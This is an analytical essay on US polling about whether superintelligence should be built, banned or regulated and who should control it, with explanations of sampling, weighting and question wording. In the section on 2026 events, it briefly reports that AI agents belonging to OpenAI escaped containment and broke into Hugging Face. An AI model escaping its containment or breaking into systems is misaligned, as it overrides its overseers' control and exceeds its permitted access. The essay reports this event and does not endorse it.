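# Public opinion on advanced AI and whether voters would choose to build powerful centralised AI systems

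## What the question asks

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, have said they intend to build it, and pollsters, mostly in the United States, have begun to ask the public whether anyone should. People who argue about AI policy often claim to know whether voters, given the choice, would build a powerful AI system under some central authority or leave it unbuilt.

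As of late November 2026, no country had held a national vote on building superintelligence. Anderson Cooper of CBS told Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, "Nobody has voted on this." Amodei agreed and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes the exchange, argues that a vote would be a mistake and that the free market already gives the public its say. But superintelligence is not on sale, and paying for a chatbot is weak evidence of what someone thinks about superintelligence.

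There has been no public vote on whether to build superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills in Congress to ban it, and Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both were still in committee after the November midterms. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill with the same aim on 8 September (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). In California, campaigners proposed a state commission to approve AI companies' public benefit plans, but the measure did not reach the November ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*). It would have regulated AI companies without asking voters whether to build superintelligence, and the local votes held that month concerned data centres. The evidence therefore has to come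 chiefly from polls, and how to interpret it depends a good deal on what each poll asked.

### Four questions in one

"Would voters choose to build it?" contains at least four questions:

- Should anyone build superintelligence at all?
- If so, on what conditions?
- Who should hold it once it exists?
- Does the issue decide how people vote?

Polls often combine separate policies in one question. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, which combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68% in support and 25% opposed. A respondent who wants a pause while Congress writes safety rules, and superintelligence afterwards, can't support the pause without also supporting the ban. The 68% figure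 doesn't show how many respondents held that view.

Even when a survey's questions are separate, the answers can be merged afterwards. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. In the survey, 64% said that superintelligence should never be developed, or should wait until someone has shown it to be safe and controllable. That figure combines 30% who said never with 34% who would wait for proof. Another 16% were content with development through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Whether people want superintelligence built now is a different question from whether they would ever accept it, so one could fairly quote the survey as showing 64% against building it now, or about half the public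 willing to see it built on some terms.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, offered a third. Only 5% had chosen the fastest option, so he said in the institute's announcement accompanying the poll that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who had picked ordinary commercial development.

The same survey asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI. This question doesn't cover who should run the finished system, and a person might want scientists to make decisions about development without wanting them to control the result.

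A large majority can hold an opinion that affects almost nobody's vote, so we need another kind of evidence to tell whether the issue decides votes, which political scientists call its salience. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

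### What the words mean

Expert-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read a description with examples: systems that carry out original research from start to finish, diagnose illness as well as specialists do, or run a company's strategy for years. They then read about "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence, which could outmanoeuvre human organisations and design better versions of itself. Respondents distinguished between the two, with 30% saying they would never build superhuman AI and 17% saying the same of expert-level AI, according to the Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

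People disagree about where expert-level AI begins. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

Definitions of superintelligence also vary by writer. The Sanders and Casar proposal covers programs that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban, describes swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. Asking voters about superintelligence defined this way would reveal little, since hardly anyone would vote for a machine that nobody can stop. The Future of Life Institute instead listed loss of control among the risks and let respondents weigh it. President Trump has started using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general,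 and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain which sense it meant. People polled in late 2026 may therefore have taken the word to mean the chatbots they already used.

"Centralised" can mean that one company, one state or one international project holds the most advanced AI. It can also mean that an AI itself governs, with no human institution above it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, explains why it might matter so much who controls AGI. Whoever first builds AGI has to decide what it will obey, and the obvious default is the project's governing board. If AI then improves itself quickly enough, the project gains a large lead, perhaps large enough to disarm rival militaries or stop other countries from catching up. The board is then close to a world government, though nobody set out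 to create one. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has far more hard power and can take it over. A state has no authority above it, although other states could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. Outsiders would find a consortium of states even harder to check, but its members could check one another, which is partly why Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies. All of this depends on very fast and concentrated progress, which Forethought calls speculative.

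An AI that governs poses a different danger from one that gives its builders power, because the builders no longer make the decisions. The Future of Life Institute listed these dangers separately, as "replace human decision-making" and "concentration of power in whoever creates technology". For each, 65% of respondents called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

Ruth is an invented voter, a retired nurse in Ohio. She would like superintelligence to exist because it might cure the dementia that killed her husband. She wouldn't accept a company controlling it, because she can't vote out the board. She wouldn't accept the federal government controlling it either, because she pictures the president she liked least in charge of it. The idea of an AI making the decisions itself appals her. She would accept a project run jointly by several democracies, each able to block the others, once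 outside scientists had tested the system.

Ruth, a hypothetical voter, hopes to see superintelligence built. She tells a pollster that it should wait until it is proven safe, and she also supports an immediate pause, so a headline writer may count her among its opponents. She can't sensibly answer a question about "centralised control of advanced AI" until she knows who would have control. She chooses her candidate for Congress based on hospital closures, so her vote doesn't show what she thinks about AI.

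### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, so each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers who come through advertisements or reward websites, or sign up on their own. Pew Research Center (2023), an American polling organisation, checked surveys against 28 known benchmarks and found that probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and opt-in samples by 5.8.

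Either kind of sample will contain too many people from some groups and too few from others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose half the respondents are graduates, in a country where graduates make up 40% of adults. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. If 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates favour some policy, weighting lowers the estimate of support from 60% to 58%. Pew Research Center typically weights on 12 characteristics, according to its *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Weighting can't correct for differences that the chosen characteristics don't capture. If the non-graduates who join online panels are more at ease with AI than those who don't, counting them more heavily won't correct for that.

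It also matters whom the sample represents. The Future of Life Institute surveyed adults, while the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) used a sample of 1,007 likely voters. Registered voters fall between the two, and Gallup's *What is the difference between registered voters and likely voters?* defines them as people who say they are registered. Likely voters are the people the pollster expects to vote, which is partly a guess because roughly a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections, and many of them tell pollsters otherwise. Screening for likely voters usually shifted American polls towards Republicans in past cycles, but Morris (2026), in *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms*, found that it shifted them a point or two towards Democrats. A sample of likely voters seems the closer match for a claim about what "voters"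 would choose, though a referendum on superintelligence might bring out different people from a midterm election.

Pollsters publish the overall percentages, called toplines, together with breakdowns by party, age and so on, called crosstabs. Both come with a margin of error, which covers the luck of the draw: a different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. At the customary 95% confidence level, for a simple random sample of n people of whom a share p gives some answer, the formula is

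margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 respondents split evenly, p is 0.5, the square root is 0.0158, and the margin is 0.031, or about 3 points either way. An even split gives the largest margin, and at 10% it falls to about 1.9 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, doubling the sample to 2,000 only reduces the margin at 50% to 2.2 points.

Results for subgroups have larger margins of error because they are based on fewer people. In a survey of 1,000, the margin for a subgroup of 200 is 6.9 points, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. The difference between two subgroups has a larger margin than either subgroup's result, because both results are uncertain. If a poll includes 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, each party's figure has a margin of about 5 points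 and the gap between them has a margin of about 7, so chance alone could produce a six-point partisan gap.

The formula doesn't account for people who have no chance of appearing in the sample, decline to answer, misunderstand the question or misreport their views. It also omits the effect of weighting, which usually widens the margin, though good pollsters include that effect in the figure they report. The formula doesn't apply to opt-in samples, because nobody knows each person's chance of selection. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR's view that reporting such a margin for these samples is "misleading".

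Elections give some idea of how much these other errors add. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone, and he concludes that a reported margin of 3 points is closer to 6 in practice. Polls about superintelligence can't be checked this way because they have no certified result. Even so, doubling the Future of Life Institute's margin of 2.2 points would leave its 64% a clear majority. The question's wording and the poll's sponsor are stronger reasons than sampling error to be careful with that figure. Edwards-Levy, in *An onslaught of midterm polling is coming*, CNN's guide to reading polls, warns that advocacy groups often publish surveys to shape the debate over policies they support.

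### What respondents had heard by the autumn of 2026

Public opinion on most issues changes slowly, but Pew notes that dramatic events can shift it, especially while people are first learning about a topic, though some of those shifts fade. Several dramatic events involving AI happened in 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, partly because he was worried about the Hugging Face breach, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026). In a clip from the same broadcast, Trump said he had no concerns about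 extinction but worried about losing to China.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Many people who had never seen the term "super intelligence" in a poll saw it in the accord's official title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

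The Future of Life Institute finished its interviews in October 2025, before these events. The AI Policy Institute's survey dates from June 2026, a month before the breach, and the Data for Progress results came out the day after Coxon resigned.

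## Polls on whether superintelligence should be built

Few pollsters have asked Americans directly whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute did, and its survey is the best starting point, although the interviews ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, months before the Hugging Face breach. Most of the 2026 polls come from organisations that don't campaign on AI, but these polls mostly asked about the pace of AI development or about regulation, which doesn't show whether people want superintelligence to exist.

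### The Future of Life Institute survey

Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reached its 2,000 respondents by text message and through an online panel. It describes all of them as randomly selected but doesn't explain how the panel recruited its members. If they were volunteers, the stated margin of error of 2.2 points is not a reliable measure of the survey's accuracy.

Before giving an opinion, respondents read the institute's description of superhuman AI, whose examples included making scientific discoveries far beyond the ability of human researchers and coordinating global shipping. They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, that supporters promise enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. Voters in a referendum would also hear from both sides, so a briefing like this may bring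 the answers closer to how people would vote. However, the results describe people who had just read about extreme risks, unlike most Americans on a given day.

Respondents then rated possible benefits as reasons to build superhuman AI, and possible harms as reasons not to. Majorities called every listed benefit a good reason to build it. The share was highest for solving all major scientific challenges (67%), followed by creating abundance (66%). It was 58% for ending disease, ageing and death, and lowest for expanding human capabilities and consciousness (53%). Similar shares called the harms good reasons not to build it, with 66% saying so of potential human extinction and of AI systems becoming impossible to control. The lowest share for any harm was 61%, for the transformation of human society and values.

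Many respondents must have seen good reasons both to build these systems and not to. For superintelligence, 67% called the science a good reason to build it and 66% called the danger of extinction a good reason not to. These figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% must have agreed with both. For expert-level AI, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build it and 64% thought the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to, so at least 47% agreed with both.

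The 67% is weak evidence that Americans favour superintelligence, even though it comes from a survey by a group that campaigns against the technology. Respondents could see a good reason to build it and a better reason not to, and they had to weigh the two only in the later question, on what should happen.

On that question, the Future of Life Institute's headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who said never and the 34% who would wait for proof of safety. One sentence in the institute's summary links the 64% to the wish for proof and then adds "or should never be developed at all", which wrongly suggests that those who said never are an additional group. Another 16% gave answers that Bryson Gillette classes as ambiguous, and 16% were content with development under current conditions. That last 16% includes the 5% of respondents who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", which leaves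 about 11% who chose normal business processes.

Opposition to expert-level AI was milder. 17% said it should never be developed, and another 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety. In its summary, Bryson Gillette reports that "just under 1-in-10" were content with its development, but its breakdown gives 17%. The breakdown is probably correct, since the subgroup results are consistent with it.

The roughly 320 people content to see superhuman AI developed were an unusual group. Two-thirds were men, 39% were under 35 and 22% worked in technology. With so few people, each percentage could be off by about five points, but that isn't enough to explain the tilt towards men.

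Respondents also said whether they supported or opposed each of several approaches to advanced AI, and they could support more than one. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and 12% opposition. Regulation modelled on that of pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, had about as much support, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. At least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, which seems contradictory unless they meant a pause first and slow progress afterwards. It is harder to reconcile the answers of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% of whom supported unrestricted development even though heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group.

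Most respondents also thought that their preferences would have little effect on the outcome. Two-thirds (67%) expected someone to develop superhuman AI, against 23% who thought that something would prevent it, and 49% expected it within five years. A person who would rather nobody built superintelligence, but is sure that somebody will, may well support heavy regulation as the best remaining option. The 73% probably includes both people with this view and people who look forward to the technology and want it developed carefully.

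### Support for a legal ban

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, the bill would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had established safety rules. It would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere.

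Data for Progress reported 68% support the following week. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that this included majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Its article paraphrases the question without quoting it, so it is unclear whether respondents saw Sanders's name, an argument against the bill, or the sponsors' definition of superintelligence. Any of these could have moved the result by several points.

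The 68% support for a permanent ban is more than double the 30% who told the Future of Life Institute "never" in 2025. Opinion may have hardened after a bad summer for AI, but the answers on offer also changed. The 2025 poll let people say they wanted to wait for proof of safety, and the question about the bill did not. If the 34% who gave that answer and the 30% who said "never" had all backed the bill, support would have reached 64% without anybody changing their mind. That is close enough to 68% to make the 68% result weak evidence of a shift towards prohibition. The forced choices in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* fit this reading, since only 21% of likely voters picked an outright ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

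A week after the Data for Progress results, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents wanted AI slowed down, but very few thought it should be stopped completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the country needed AI to stay competitive.

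It would be easy to read this as a rebuttal of the 68%, and I suspect some people who dislike the bill will.

The two polls had different subjects, though. CBS's respondents were thinking about AI as a whole, including the chatbots they use and tools that might find new drugs. The bill would allow these uses once a regulator had written rules, and would permanently ban only superintelligence. Someone can want medical AI, dislike the current pace of development and support the ban without contradiction.

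### How fast AI is moving

Pollsters without a stake in AI policy have mostly asked about how fast AI is developing, and their headline figures for 2026 are similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults interviewed between 17 and 23 February said "too quickly". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% for 24 to 28 September. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

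The shares saying AI is developing too fast, 63% in Pew's survey and 64% in AP-NORC's, suggest that opinion changed little through the spring and summer, but the other answers make that less certain. In Pew's survey, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's, 27% said about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and 8% said too slow, which leaves almost nobody unsure. Some of the people who told Pew they weren't sure would presumably have chosen "about right" in the AP-NORC poll.

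Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll do not reliably show whether worry about the speed of AI rose or fell, because they used different questions and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States. The headline share of respondents who thought AI was moving too quickly was one point higher in AP-NORC's poll. Excluding those who were unsure, it was ten points lower, at 65% compared with Pew's 75%.

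Even a single pollster's results vary with the wording of the question. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying AI was moving "too fast" in a poll of 9 to 11 May. When it asked a similar question three weeks later, the figure ranged from 59% among independents to 71% among Democrats, so the overall share was almost certainly lower. Only 1% or 2% in either poll wanted AI to move faster. The small share wanting faster progress is the most consistent result in all this polling, although AP-NORC put it at 8%.

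Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released in March, found that a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This result measures surprise, and people enthusiastic about AI could give the same answer, though it is sometimes grouped with the other poll findings.

Poll results on age are mixed. In YouGov's poll, 28% of adults under 45 said the pace of AI development was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who wanted superhuman AI delayed or forbidden were older than average, while CBS News reports that views don't closely follow age. The polls used different age bands and questions, and it would be unwise to predict from them that an older electorate, as in most midterms,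 would be more hostile to superintelligence than the adult population.

People who say AI is moving too fast might want companies to take an extra year over each model, or they might want AI development to end altogether. Poll questions about pace count both groups together, even with a perfect sample.

### Regulation

Support for more regulation is at least as broad as unease about speed. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, while 13% said it was. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, respondents could say that the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In February and March, 65% said too little and 26% said about right. In June and July, 68% said too little and 8% said too much.

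Other polls have asked about regulating AI for a specific purpose. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll for Reuters in which 68% of Americans agreed that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should do so for economic stability. In the same poll, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

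Keeping AI under human control is hard to object to, and even the heads of the companies trying to build superintelligence say they want it. The eight in ten who agree must include both opponents and supporters of superintelligence. Opponents can agree because they think control is impossible and the technology should therefore not exist, while supporters can agree because they think engineers will manage to control it.

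Some pollsters have included a downside of regulation in their questions. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, cites a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans want the government to prioritise AI safety even if that slows development. This is more informative than asking about safety alone, but the downside is vague. Respondents may have imagined a chatbot being released slightly later. The choice would have been harder if the question had mentioned, say, a ten-year delay to a cancer treatment or what a rival country might do in the meantime.

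### Trends since 2018

Comparisons over time are only dependable when a pollster has repeated the same question to similar samples. Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest such series here. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, a couple of weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned. By August 2023 it was 52%. Then the series went flat: 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10% over the same eight months, and was 9% in 2026. (Pew also has a figure of 37% for 2021, but it used a different wording that year.)

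The large change came early, when most people were first hearing about chatbots. The total barely moved over the next three years, even as AI systems became much more capable. But on another question that Pew repeated, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The latest reading is from June, so it can't show any effect of the Hugging Face breach or the September warnings.

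Quinnipiac also repeated its question about regulation, and the share saying the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Annenberg could check for change more reliably because 1,241 of its respondents took part in both of its 2026 surveys. The share saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points between the two, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed. Among the people interviewed twice, the share rose by 3.4 points, again with an interval that just includes zero. The surveys could detect a large shift, since they found that opposition to new local data centres rose by almost 12 points over the same four months, far more than chance would explain.

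Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. This was down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

These series are all about AI in general, and only one-off polls cover superintelligence or similar systems. In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Of those surveyed, 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, and the rest did neither. Five years later, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

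The 27%, 63% and 64% figures would be misleading as a trend because the surveys asked different questions. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines closer to expert-level AI than to superintelligence, and their respondents could take a neutral position. The 2023 figure is about the aim of regulation. The 64% from 2025 includes 34% who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety, some of whom might well have rejected a policy of preventing it. Pew's series gives good reason to think the public became warier of AI after 2022, but how much opposition to superintelligence itself has grown is unknown.

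### Why the majorities can't be added together

Three of the poll results are easy to confuse because each was 64%. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and 64% supported an immediate pause. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI is developing too quickly. The table lists these with the other main results.

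| Position | Source and dates | Sample | What respondents chose or supported | Share | Could superintelligence come later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Future of Life Institute, 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% | No |
| Not until safe | Future of Life Institute, same survey | 2,000 adults | Wait for proof that it is safe and controllable | 34% | Yes, after proof |
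| Pause | Future of Life Institute, same survey | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% | Yes, after proof |
| Slow | Future of Life Institute, same survey | 2,000 adults | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | Yes |
| Too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 64% | Not asked |
| Regulate | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | Not asked |
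| Ban and pause | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | 68% | No |

Only the first two rows can be added together, because they are alternative answers to one question. The other rows overlap by unknown amounts. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, for example, 64% said never or not until safe, and 64% supported a pause. These could be the same people, or the two groups could have as little as 28% of the sample in common. The true overlap is probably large, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. Results from different surveys have no shared sample in which to measure overlap.

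Ruth, the invented nurse from Ohio, could be counted in most of the table. She would wait for proof of safety, supports a pause, and thinks that AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little. Her brother-in-law Dale, also invented, believes that nobody should ever build a machine cleverer than people. He supports the pause as well, and agrees with her about the pace and the government. Both might back the Sanders and Casar bill, Dale for the ban and Ruth for the pause. But if a panel of scientists declared a system safe ten years later and the country voted on whether to switch it on, Ruth would vote yes and Dale would vote no.

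The Future of Life Institute's figures give a rough idea of how opinion might stand at the start of a vote on building superintelligence. About 30% of respondents are opposed whatever happens, 16% are in favour, 34% want proof first, and 16% have ambiguous views. If everyone in those four groups voted, supporters would need to win over roughly two-thirds of the last two groups. Whether they could would depend heavily on what counts as proof. The institute's summary mentions scientific agreement, but not how much or among which scientists. The 34% would include both a voter who thinks no test could ever be good enough, and so is in effect opposed, and one who would accept a company's own safety report, and so is close to saying yes.

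## Polls on who should control advanced AI

A voter who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe might still vote against it because of who would control it. The Future of Life Institute asked a closely related question: who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national regulatory agencies a very close second. Independent scientific organisations were third and technology companies fourth. About half of adults favoured either international or independent scientific organisations.

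Concentration of power was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, according to 65% of respondents. The share was 75% among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, and 48% among those who scored badly. For expert-level AI, 63% of all respondents gave much the same answer. The objection applies to any builder, whether a company, a state or a group of states. But respondents rated the other harms about as highly, so there is little sign that concentrated power worried them more.

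### A company

Few Americans want to leave decisions about AI to AI companies. Anthropic (2026) paid for a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each had 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently trust several institutions, but none reached half. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so any effect of its sponsorship would probably have raised the 15% figure.

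In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 61% chose some part of government to oversee AI, with 26% choosing state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The technology industry was the most common single answer, at 28%, only because support for government was split across three options. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

When polls offer a choice between one government option and one company option, respondents prefer the government option by a wide margin. In AI Policy Institute polling, likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

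Many Americans, however, think AI companies should be able to refuse some government demands. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 adults, taken during a dispute between Anthropic and the American government over military use of the company's models. Of those polled, 53% said AI companies should be free to keep their technology out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies must give the military full access. Two-thirds thought companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagreed.

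The balance of opinion looked quite different four months later. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 adults surveyed in June, 49% wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety and 15% wanted the companies to. In the same survey, 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a system that poses a risk.

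In both polls, more people sided with whoever was trying to hold the technology back, which was a company refusing the army in February and a government stopping a release in June. I don't think this shows that opinion reversed between the two polls. Someone could give both sets of answers because they want companies and governments to be able to stop each other. If so, the answers would be a poor basis for giving either of them sole control of superintelligence.

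### A national government

Far more Americans want the government involved in AI than trust it to make the decisions. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should help develop and regulate AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Fox News (2026) found in January that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. People can consistently want the government to regulate AI and doubt that the current one would do it well.

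More than half of MAGA supporters (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%) did have confidence, which is surprising because conservatives are often wary of federal power. Many of them were probably thinking of the Trump administration, which was in office when they answered. A system built by the government would pass to the next administration, and a poll taken under one president is a weak guide to how people would feel about that.

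Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models. The government led by 30% to 14%. The other 56% trusted both, trusted neither or didn't know.

The polls also don't settle how much of the government's role people want Washington to have. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% weren't sure. Fox News found more support for the states than for Congress, but it listed the president separately and seems to have given people no easy way to say they didn't know. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of likely voters wanted to stop states from making their own AI rules. Most would let states regulate, at least for now. Half would allow it until a federal law replaces the states' rules, and 20% would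 allow it with no end date.

Fear of the companies has nevertheless grown relative to fear of the state. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52% of registered voters in June named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% named big government. In 2019, 58% named big government and 35% Big Tech. The change since 2019 is far too large to be chance, but the five-point lead in 2026 could be, because the margin of error on that gap is about 6 points with 1,002 respondents.

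Respondents who fear both the government and technology companies had to pick one, so the 52% includes people who would also fear the government running superintelligence. A government project would probably depend on technology companies for its chips and staff, which would give people who distrust both two reasons to oppose it.

### Regulation, ownership and a state-run project

In June 2026, three months before he announced the bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund. Governments use such funds to invest surplus state revenue for long-term savings and economic stability (Schena, 2026). Sanders's fund would get its assets from a one-time tax, payable in stock.

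Verasight randomly gave respondents one of two versions of a question about making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 69% when the question didn't mention Sanders and 64% when it did. If half the sample saw each version, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points, so naming him may not have reduced overall support. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* reports that strong support was three points higher when the question named him.

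His name may matter because people can tell from it whose project this is. In August 2025, when the Trump administration was taking government stakes in companies, The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll in which 83% of Republicans favoured such stakes and 51% of Democrats opposed them. The two policies differ, but voters of both parties seem able to accept public ownership when their own side proposes it.

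The 69% comes from a question about who owns the stock, so it doesn't show support for the government running AI. The details of the bill cover control. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and use them to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The press release also suggests an initial payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in the country, and some respondents who had heard of the plan may have been thinking of the payment rather than the commission.

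Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports another poll, from July, in which 1,000 adults could tick any of seven ideas for AI policy. The most popular, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay the money out as a dividend. That is well below 69%, although a tax is different from a transfer of stock, and ticking items on a list takes more initiative than agreeing to a single proposal. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) says that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in its specifics. Respondents also didn't hear the critics' argument that a forced transfer violates property rights and would drive AI development abroad.

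Regulation, public ownership and a state-run project would each give the government a different kind of power. Suppose a company has finished a new model and its testers think it could help someone make a weapon.

Under regulation, the company owns the model and wants to sell it, and a government agency can refuse permission without losing anything. Under Sanders's plan, the commission would vote from inside the company, and if it blocked a release, the public fund would lose its share of the profit. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects to public ownership for this reason, arguing that it ties the public interest to the companies' profits and valuations. A government that has promised everyone an AI dividend has a motive to be lenient with the companies that pay it.

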